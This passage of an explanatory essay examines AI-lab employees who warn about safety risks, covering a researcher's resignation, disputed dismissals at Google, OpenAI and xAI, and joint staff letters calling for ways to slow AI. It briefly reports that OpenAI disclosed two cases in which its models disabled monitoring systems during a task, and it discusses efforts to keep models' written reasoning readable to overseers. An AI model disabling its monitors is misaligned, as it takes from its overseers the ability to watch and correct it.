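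Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who had been on Britain's school mathematics team with Coxon, called the account broadly accurate. But Benton had left Anthropic for METR in late August, so only two of these three supporters, Hubinger and Marks, could still lose their jobs there.

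Hubinger agreed with only part of what Coxon had written. He confirmed that people at Anthropic sincerely fear human extinction, but he did not say that the company was irresponsible, and his phrase "trying its best" suggests he thought otherwise. His estimate also covered a longer period, running to 2036, whereas Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away.

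Even so, Hubinger's reply was unusual because he was responsible for the work he described as unfinished. His public support also helped Coxon in a way that private sympathy couldn't, since anyone who wanted to dismiss Coxon as a nervous junior researcher now had to dismiss the head of alignment science too. It is less clear how much Hubinger risked. He replied before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who soon said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him. But Hubinger had worked under Amodei long enough to have a fair idea of how he would react.

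### The critics of his forecast

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future, and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown would cost it money. That is a reason to be cautious about Huang's motives, but his doubts could still be correct.

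In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away, which turned out to be wrong. One person's mistake is weak evidence about Coxon, but it shows that insiders can be wrong about dates even when they know the technology well.

Coxon's warning is also very hard to check because it concerns future systems rather than today's, as *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) stresses. Axios called such warnings impossible to validate, but still thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Coxon did offer one nearer date, telling The Wall Street Journal that in some of the most aggressive scenarios, things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. If that hasn't happened by then, his timing will look worse, though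 he said only that it could.

A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. According to Mint, Coxon did suggest, in general terms, that AI companies coordinate, and he thought a temporary halt to making models more capable might be necessary.

Supporters of faster AI development saw a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Researchers at nonprofits had quickly spread Coxon's posts, and some of those nonprofits have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. A first speaker needs advice and publicity, so the fact that Coxon received both is weak evidence of a prior plan.

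### What company leaders said next

Within days, the heads of rival AI companies agreed publicly that it was time to slow down. Several of them had already been moving that way, so their agreement doesn't show that one researcher changed their minds. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the joint letter of July. Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. The week before Coxon resigned, Altman warned officials from the G20 countries that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted fast. Two days before, OpenAI had raised unresolved safety questions about AI that helps to build its successors, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts. The Hugging Face incident had also worried many people.

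Coxon's posts probably affected the timing and made it harder for leaders to stay silent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that more than 100 million people saw them within days, compared with 6.1 million views for Leike's and about a million for Sharma's. Leike was far more senior than Coxon, so rank can't explain the difference.

Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who resent an industry may welcome a critic from inside it, even if their complaint is about electricity bills. Lichtenberg also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread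 a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

The leaders also gave up little by agreeing. Axios quotes a New York politician who accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. Not all governments followed them. President Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the United States needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

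### Leaving before or after the shares vest

Mills contrasts Coxon with other researchers who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". The contrast implies that someone who leaves with nothing is more believable. Coxon made a similar point, saying he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

His share grant isn't public, but suppose it was the same as our engineer's, $2.4 million over four years, with the first shares vesting after six months. Leaving two months before that date would have cost him $300,000. If he had waited and then resigned, he would still have given up the other $2.1 million, which would have taken another three and a half years to earn at a company he no longer wanted to work for.

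Kokotajlo left after his shares had vested, and he may have risked more. The $1.7 million or so was payment for work he had already done, and he could have kept it by signing a form. We can therefore tell little about what a person sacrificed from when their shares vested, unless we also know what the company could do to them afterwards.

Leaving early answers critics who say that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to seem powerful and raise their valuations. A person with no Anthropic shares gains nothing if Anthropic's valuation rises. Coxon does have OpenAI shares, so he could profit if frightening talk made all AI companies look more valuable. But he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and called for a slowdown that would probably reduce its value, so the simplest explanation is that he meant what he wrote.

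However, Coxon became a well-known figure in AI safety overnight, and some people would give up $300,000 for that. He says the response surprised him, and nobody could have counted on 100 million readers. His sacrifice is therefore decent evidence that he was sincere, but no evidence that he was right, because people also give up large sums for mistaken beliefs.

Leaving later does not show that somebody was insincere. A researcher who first sees something alarming in her third year had no reason to leave in her first. Someone with children or a visa may need savings before she can afford to resign. Coxon's OpenAI shares may have given him that freedom, in which case he too left after vesting, though his vested shares were in a different company. A critic who still holds vested shares in the company she criticises loses money if people act on her warning.

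Employees who stay are the easiest to accuse of hype, because they still have shares that could rise in value. But Hubinger seems unlikely to have raised Anthropic's valuation by telling investors that the company had no plan for controlling the technology it was racing to build.

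## Employees dismissed after raising concerns

Evan Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he backed Coxon's warning, which left the company to decide what would happen to him. Several employees of Google, OpenAI and xAI have lost their jobs after raising concerns, and say the concerns were the reason. Google and OpenAI gave other reasons, and xAI had given none when one of the employees sued it. No court appears to have decided who is right in any of these cases.

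### Timnit Gebru and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One risk was that the models pick up biases from their training text. A manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google wouldn't meet them. She also emailed an internal group to complain about how the company treated women and minorities.

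In December, Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation, effective immediately because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant work and reached reviewers too late. Both sides agree that she set the conditions and sent the email, but they disagree about whether this amounted to a resignation and whether the paper was the real problem.

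More than 2,000 Google employees, and even more people outside the company, signed a letter supporting Gebru. They asked Google to explain its decision about the paper and to commit to research integrity. Within days the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had led some staff to doubt their place at Google, and promised a review. Google later changed how it handles the departure of senior staff, but it didn't reinstate her. In February 2021 it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

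In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of its Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK reported that the company had investigated alleged leaks, but it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls on his blog thezvi. OpenAI has said those concerns did not lead to his departure. Both sides accept that he sent a document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for sending it if he had not raised security concerns.

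### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and soon rose to a senior engineering post. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026. He claims he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from promoting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He probably stressed lawbreaking because California's whistleblower law protects people who report it, but might not protect those who warn about a lawful danger.

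Unusually, Kim says that the head of the company, Musk, agreed with him and wanted proper safety testing. He alleges that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that Kim also accuses Ba of telling him that "AI will kill us all anyway", and of misrepresenting a coding model's figures to avoid an audit that European rules required. Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in mid-September 2025, but before he could, Ba called him into his office and said they should part ways.

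These are allegations that Kim's lawyers wrote to win a case. xAI and SpaceX had not commented when the news broke, and no reply or ruling seems to have followed by late 2026. Part of the story is confirmed. xAI apologised in 2025 after its chatbot, Grok, produced extremist rants and likened itself to Hitler, which the company blamed on outdated code and manipulation by users. The episode suggests that Kim had good reason to worry about Grok, but Kim could still have been dismissed for an unrelated reason.

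If Kim's account is true, raising a concern internally can fail even when the most powerful person in the company shares it, because the immediate supervisor controls the employee's job. Ba would also have had a personal motive, since the presentation might have shown the leaders that he was defying Musk. Ba, who knows best why he acted, left xAI in February 2026 to return to academia.

Kim sued days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, and a week after the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced him as its president. A company about to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to settle embarrassing claims. That may explain the timing of the suit, but Kim could have chosen the same date whether or not his claims were true.

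### An executive who opposed erotica on ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would allow ChatGPT to produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarizes The Wall Street Journal's report.

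If the accusation is true, OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss her, regardless of her views on erotica. If it's false, she will struggle to refute it in public, because companies keep such investigations confidential, partly to protect the colleague who complained. Outsiders have little evidence except one short statement from each side.

### Three safety researchers and a leak inquiry

Far more is public about Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed on October 1, 2026. All three had worked on an influential 2025 paper about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. People can read this reasoning and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. The three wanted AI companies to preserve people's ability to do this.

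In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies should agree not to build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel. He then wrote a similar proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

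Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help it read the logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

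On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

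A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). The three say OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told KJZZ that the three, individually or together, had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

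The day before, the three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny the leak and give their own version of events. The two accounts conflict less than one might expect:

| Point | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Leak to The Information | Investigated it, but its public statements name no source | None of them was the source |
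| Disappearing Signal messages | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | Korbak calls them a basic security practice |
| Contact with outside researchers | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | The contact was part of their jobs, and they shared no secrets |
| Executive's email | It had no problem with Wang's access itself | Wang opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
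| Concerns about safety | Not the reason | The real reason, according to Balesni |

The letter's denial of the leak doesn't fully answer OpenAI's public accusation, which is broader. A researcher could break a rule on sensitive information without ever speaking to a journalist, for example by sending a permitted document over a forbidden app. The three also argue that the leak hurt them by undermining the agreement they were trying to arrange between companies. This makes them less likely to be the sources, though a source can misjudge an article's effects.

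Wang's case is the hardest to connect with the others. She says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked to have the access removed nearly a year before her dismissal, but the IT department never did so. Her inbox and the executive's appeared as one, so she couldn't see whom a message was for. OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened the executive's email. She could have done so without realising it, so both accounts may be partly true.

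Korbak and colleagues ended by asking OpenAI to give outside assessors the access Altman had promised in September, stop making its models harder to monitor, and set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed. Both sides therefore say they want the same policies, but they disagree about why three people who argued for those policies no longer work at OpenAI.

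OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems during a task, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These cases make the researchers' worry about monitoring more credible, but they are not evidence of what the researchers did with company information. No fuller explanation of the dismissals or ruling on them seems to have appeared by late November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Mowshowitz still wrote only that OpenAI had "ostensibly" dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately.

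### Why the reason is hard to establish from outside

The timing of a dismissal is sometimes evidence of retaliation. If an engineer gives one big safety presentation a year, an unrelated dismissal has only about a 1-in-50 chance of falling in the week before it, so the timing in Kim's story is suspicious. But managers don't choose dates at random. A manager who already meant to dismiss an engineer for poor work would be unlikely to let him address the company's leaders first. Journalists are also more likely to report a dismissal that came just before a safety presentation than one that came in a quiet week.

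Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation when the person objects often. If a researcher criticises company policy every week, any dismissal will come within a week of her latest criticism, even if the reason is theft. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all expressed alarm in public shortly before the inquiry, but doing so was almost a routine part of their work.

Managers can also have more than one motive. Someone who finds a critic exhausting may look harder for a violation, find a real one and sincerely believe it is the reason for the dismissal. It then matters whether the company would have dismissed a quieter employee for the same violation. Wang had signed the July letter calling for slower AI development, but Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, so her signature alone can't explain why the company chose her.

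The best test would be to compare the three with colleagues who did the same things, but the result depends on which colleagues we choose. Suppose 100 employees used disappearing messages with outsiders, ten of them were outspoken critics, and OpenAI dismissed three, all critics. Three people picked at random from the 100 would all be critics only about once in 1,350 times, so the dismissals would be strong evidence that OpenAI targeted critics. But suppose investigators had good reason to look only at five people who had talked to Greenblatt, and four of these were critics. Three people picked at random from the five would all be critics 40% of the time, so the dismissals would be hardly any evidence of targeting.

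OpenAI knows the real numbers. The Journal reported that the security team also questioned others, who would make a natural comparison, but outsiders don't know who they were, what they had done or whether they kept their jobs.

Confidentiality makes it hard for either side to prove its case. A company might have to confirm that a design is real to prove that somebody leaked it. The researcher might have to publish a message to show that it was harmless, which would break the confidentiality rule he denies breaking. Disappearing messages make this worse, because deleting even an innocent conversation looks suspicious and destroys the evidence that could clear him.

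Even officials can struggle to get records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and a court could decide both claims without determining why anyone lost a job.

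In safety work, the alleged offence can also be hard to tell apart from the job. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, according to Forlini. He had to talk to outside investigators, who would have been of little use if they couldn't get frank answers from him. Whether a list of his contacts made him look diligent or disloyal would therefore depend on what he was allowed to tell them.

What he was allowed to tell them is disputed. OpenAI refers to clear policies, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along. Both may be right if OpenAI had clear general rules about secrets but none that fitted an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing anyone's messages by publishing the rules that applied in August, with their dates.

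The company had reasons to worry about leaks. That autumn, Anthropic gave METR's staff broad access to its systems but told its own employees not to share model designs with them because of the high risk of leaks. The Free Press Journal reports that a man was arrested a few weeks before the dismissals for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. A nervous security team might dismiss people on thin evidence, regardless of their views on safety. Balesni said on X that part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation by paranoid and sleepless people.

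Aschenbrenner's case looks similar, since OpenAI also accused him of leaking and he also admitted sending something to outside researchers. OpenAI may have found a convenient charge against safety staff, or safety staff may break such rules more often because they talk to outsiders more than other employees do. Two disputed cases are too few to choose between these explanations.

Establishing why someone was dismissed doesn't necessarily bring a quick ruling either. SpaceX dismissed four engineers in June 2022, the day after they circulated an open letter criticising Musk's sexual remarks, and four more within weeks. The company openly cited their role in "conceiving, writing, and distributing" the letter. The eight sued in 2024. In November 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could take their claims to open court rather than private arbitration, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired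 After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports. By then, more than four years after the first dismissals, no court had yet examined the claims themselves.

### How a dismissal can silence those who stay

A colleague deciding whether to raise a concern needs to know how likely OpenAI is to dismiss her, rather than why it dismissed anyone else. Even a justified dismissal can raise her estimate of that risk.

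Suppose our engineer with $1.2 million in unvested shares thinks there is a 20% chance that her company punishes critics. She puts her risk of losing her job for raising a concern at 30% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall risk is then 7.6%, and her expected loss is about $91,000.

Now the company dismisses three outspoken colleagues and won't explain exactly why. She guesses that the chance of this was 50% if the company punishes critics and 10% if it is fair, since a fair company might have caught them breaking a rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her company punishes critics rises from 20% to 56%. Her risk of dismissal is now almost 18%, and her expected loss is about $211,000. The figures are invented, but she has reasoned correctly from what she knows, and she would reason the same way if all three colleagues had in fact broken a rule.

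A convincing explanation could reverse this. If the company proved that the three had sold secret designs to a competitor, she could see that a fair employer would have been just as likely to dismiss them as a vindictive one, and she would have no reason to move from her original 20%.

An employee also has to work out what is forbidden. If a company says it dismissed somebody for emailing a particular file, colleagues can avoid sending such files and keep talking to outside experts. If they hear only about a "breach of trust", the cautious ones may stop talking to outsiders altogether. But clear reasons aren't always reassuring. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. An employee who learns that a colleague lost his job for going to the board knows what is forbidden, but obeying the rule keeps her from telling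 the people who most need to hear her concerns.

A dismissal can also keep other employees silent even if it frightens nobody. In Granovetter's model of a crowd, each person acts only once enough others have, so removing one person with a low threshold can keep everyone else from acting. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all criticised OpenAI or the pace of AI under their own names, so their thresholds were probably among the lowest in the company. A colleague who would have spoken after two others did may now stay silent because those two no longer work there.

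A company can't easily repair the damage by saying that it welcomes criticism. As Mowshowitz argues, OpenAI would have said it supported openness whether or not it meant it. Staff can learn more from actions that a vindictive company wouldn't take, such as promoting someone who had embarrassed it or publishing clear rules about contact with outsiders.

The people who lost their jobs may also make the fear worse. According to KJZZ, Wang wrote that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She had good reasons to publicise her case, including the hope that colleagues would object, but an engineer who believes her may decide it is sensible to keep quiet.

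A dismissal that looks unjust can frighten other employees, but it can also make them angry enough to speak, especially if they can do it in large numbers. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest after Gebru's departure, and some of them had probably never criticised the company before.

### What evidence there is of such an effect

Most of the evidence that the October dismissals silenced people comes from the three researchers. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He may well be right, and he knows more people at OpenAI than most outsiders do. But he has a grievance, and the colleagues who contacted him are likely to be his friends and those who were most upset, so even if their fear is real, it may not be typical.

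Some former OpenAI employees also reacted with alarm. According to thezvi, Pamela Mishkin warned staff that they could be fired at any moment, and Girish Sastry wrote that the company habitually gave vague explanations and waited for people to forget. Neither still worked there, so their comments are better evidence of distrust among former employees than of silence among current ones.

Mowshowitz also observed in October that people at OpenAI had said nothing about the dismissals. Fear could explain their silence, which contrasts with the quick protest at Google. But Google had well over 100,000 employees, so even 2,000 signatures were a small minority. OpenAI's staff may also have kept quiet on a lawyer's advice, because they had heard enough internally to believe the company, or because they didn't want to judge a private dispute between people they knew. The company had also just endorsed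 the researchers' requests, which left potential protesters with less to demand.

There is some evidence against a lasting effect, since any fear that Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 caused had not silenced everyone at OpenAI two years later. In all, 394 of its employees signed the letter of July 2026. Not long before he lost his own job, Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. However, many of these people had joined after Aschenbrenner left, or worked in a company that had since become more tolerant.

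OpenAI could measure the effect better than anyone outside, by counting the concerns that staff raised each month before and after October 1 and the share raised anonymously. If people had become more afraid, they would probably report less, and a larger share of the reports would be anonymous. Comparing the numbers with Anthropic's over the same months would help, because the Hugging Face attack may have led to more reports everywhere. Reports could also fall because OpenAI had fixed some of the problems, so somebody would have to check whether staff were still seeing things that worried them.

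Outside assessors could ask staff directly, but a frightened employee may not want to talk to them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations would place assessors inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, disclosed that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Either way, the company would learn the name of anyone outside the approved group before that person had explained what they were afraid of.

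## Speaking together through joint letters and matched reports

An assessor who has to tell a company which employee raised a concern can do little to protect her, but colleagues who sign their names next to hers may do more. A joint letter spreads the risk of punishment among its signers, shows each of them who else agrees, and is hard for the company to dismiss as one person's grievance.

Suppose our engineer, with her $1.2 million of unvested shares, works for a company that would respond to any critical letter by dismissing three of its signers at random. If 13 people sign, she has a 23% chance of dismissal and an expected loss of about $277,000. If 1,134 sign, her chance falls to about 0.3% and her expected loss to about $3,200. A real company would probably pick the organiser, or someone managers already wanted to get rid of, which would put a few signers at higher risk than these averages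 and leave most at lower risk.

Organisers have therefore often been people the company couldn't fire. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, organised the 2024 Right to Warn letter with Daniel Ziegler, who had left in 2021. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo after reading about OpenAI's exit contracts and represented the group for free, according to AIWI. Outsiders also organised a letter about military AI in February 2026. Allwork.Space's *More than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the big letter that July. Current staff then only have to sign, although one of them must still be the first to show the draft to a colleague.

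### Four letters

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The other three letters were about AI risks, and far smaller shares of the workforce signed them.

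In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would also not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before publishing.

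*We Will Not Be Divided* (2026) began with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signers, all from Google and OpenAI, urged their own leaders to refuse as well.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) had the most signers and made the mildest request. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the option to slow development in case AI begins to improve itself faster than people can control. As The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out, they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, though some reports described the letter as a call for slower development.

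| Letter | Main demand | Signers | Anonymous | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Directors resign and Altman returns | 747 of 770 staff | None reported | Altman returned within days |
| A Right to Warn, 2024 | Companies protect staff who warn about risks | 13 | 46% | OpenAI pointed to its existing channels, and lawmakers took up the issue |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Google and OpenAI refuse certain military uses | 957 by March 4 | About half, at an early count | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
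| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | The US government supports work on tools for slowing AI | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,386 | 24% on the first day | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The Right to Warn letter was the smallest, but it may have had the most lasting influence. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate, and mentioned an anonymous hotline it had opened about two months earlier. Google didn't comment. But AIWI credits the episode with influencing several bills, including the federal proposal to protect AI whistleblowers. The scandal over OpenAI's exit contracts had broken only weeks before, so it's hard to say how much the letter added.

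Some of its named signers have also done well since. Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic hired Ziegler and William Saunders. Their careers offer some reassurance to a researcher who wonders if signing would make her unemployable, but Anthropic is unusually keen to hire people who worry about safety.

*We Will Not Be Divided* shows that a long list of names may not be enough. More than 160 Google employees had signed when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on the letter, and within a week the total was 957, according to Kim's *우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (2026). Altman told OpenAI staff that the company shared Anthropic's limits, but it soon agreed to supply the Pentagon. After an outcry, it added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and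 promised to renegotiate parts of it. Customers had also boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee had resigned, so these concessions can't be credited to the letter alone.

Google signed its own agreement for classified military work in late April while its researchers protested, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Close to 600 employees had signed a separate letter against the deal. In 2018, by contrast, Google dropped Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, after thousands of employees objected.

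Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees what had changed. They said their bargaining power had been weakened by layoffs and by managers' belief that AI might replace engineers. Google had also shut down the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal or the letter against it. Most of Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was only doing what they did.

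The February letter did make another joint action easier, because the people who signed it didn't have to find one another again. Within two weeks, employees of rival companies signed a court filing supporting Anthropic's legal fight with the government. Fortune (2026) called the filing an unusual show of solidarity.

### Why OpenAI's staff agreed in a weekend

In November 2023, 747 OpenAI employees signed a letter under extreme time pressure. In June 2024, only four current OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn*, all anonymously. Its organisers probably approached few people, so we can't compare the two numbers as measures of support. Still, the staff in 2023 had strong reasons to act that an employee with a safety concern usually lacks.

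Many OpenAI employees were about to become rich, because investors were planning to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the sale was at risk if Altman didn't return. An employee who wanted to sell therefore had a financial reason to sign, whatever she thought of him.

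The signers also risked little by threatening to resign. Fortune (2023) reported that just before midnight on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman would lead a new AI laboratory there, and the staff letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. The signers would have backed their boss if Altman returned, and they could follow him to Microsoft otherwise.

Once most of the company had signed, it was also risky not to. Only 23 names were missing from the letter at Monday's count, and anyone with a staff list could have worked out whose they were. The last hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what people wanted than the first hundred.

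Money doesn't fully explain the revolt. The board had given staff little explanation, and many may have admired Altman or feared the company would collapse. But Platformer concluded from it that most employees preferred a conventional startup, whose success would make their shares worth millions, to the slow and cautious laboratory OpenAI had once promised to be.

The episode shows that busy engineers can organise in three days when doing so protects their savings, pleases their boss and keeps them with their friends. Their silence about safety therefore can't be explained by an inability to organise. A letter asking a company to delay a profitable model puts those motives in conflict, because every signer with shares would lose money if it worked.

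### Why asking a government costs less

*Pacing the Frontier* avoids most of this conflict. It accuses nobody, reveals nothing confidential and asks a government, not the signers' managers, to act. If governments ever used the tools, all the leading companies would slow down together. Our engineer's shares might lose some value, but her company wouldn't fall behind a competitor that had kept going.

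Her managers could accept that too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but a company that does so alone risks defeat. An employee who asks for a way to stop every company is therefore offering her own a way out of this dilemma, rather than asking it to stop alone and lose.

Many of those managers signed, including Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape it. A junior researcher at Anthropic who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive. Signing was less comfortable at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg complained the same day that rival labs talked too much about doom.

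The wording also helped. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), Mowshowitz credits three choices by the organisers: asking only for preparation, writing of "pacing" AI instead of pausing it, and not spelling out how bad the worst outcome could be. People could therefore sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown was needed yet or how likely AI was to kill everyone.

Signatories could add comments under their own names, and 70 of the first 1,134 did. Leo Gao of OpenAI warned of a point at which AI's ability to create better AI takes off like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Keeping the comments separate is sensible because a cautious colleague can sign the shared text without having to defend Gao's comparison.

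Even so, only a small share of employees signed. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the number of signers on the first evening by the number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. LinkedIn's employee counts are rough, and many employees may not have heard about the letter that day. A much higher proportion of famous researchers signed, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on them.

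Signing the request required little sacrifice, so a signature is weaker evidence of alarm. Amodei signed it and continued to run Anthropic, which trains frontier models. Jacob Coxon also signed it, and six weeks later he left Anthropic because he thought it was irresponsible. Their signatures show that both men wanted the option to slow down, but not that they agreed about what Anthropic was doing in the meantime.

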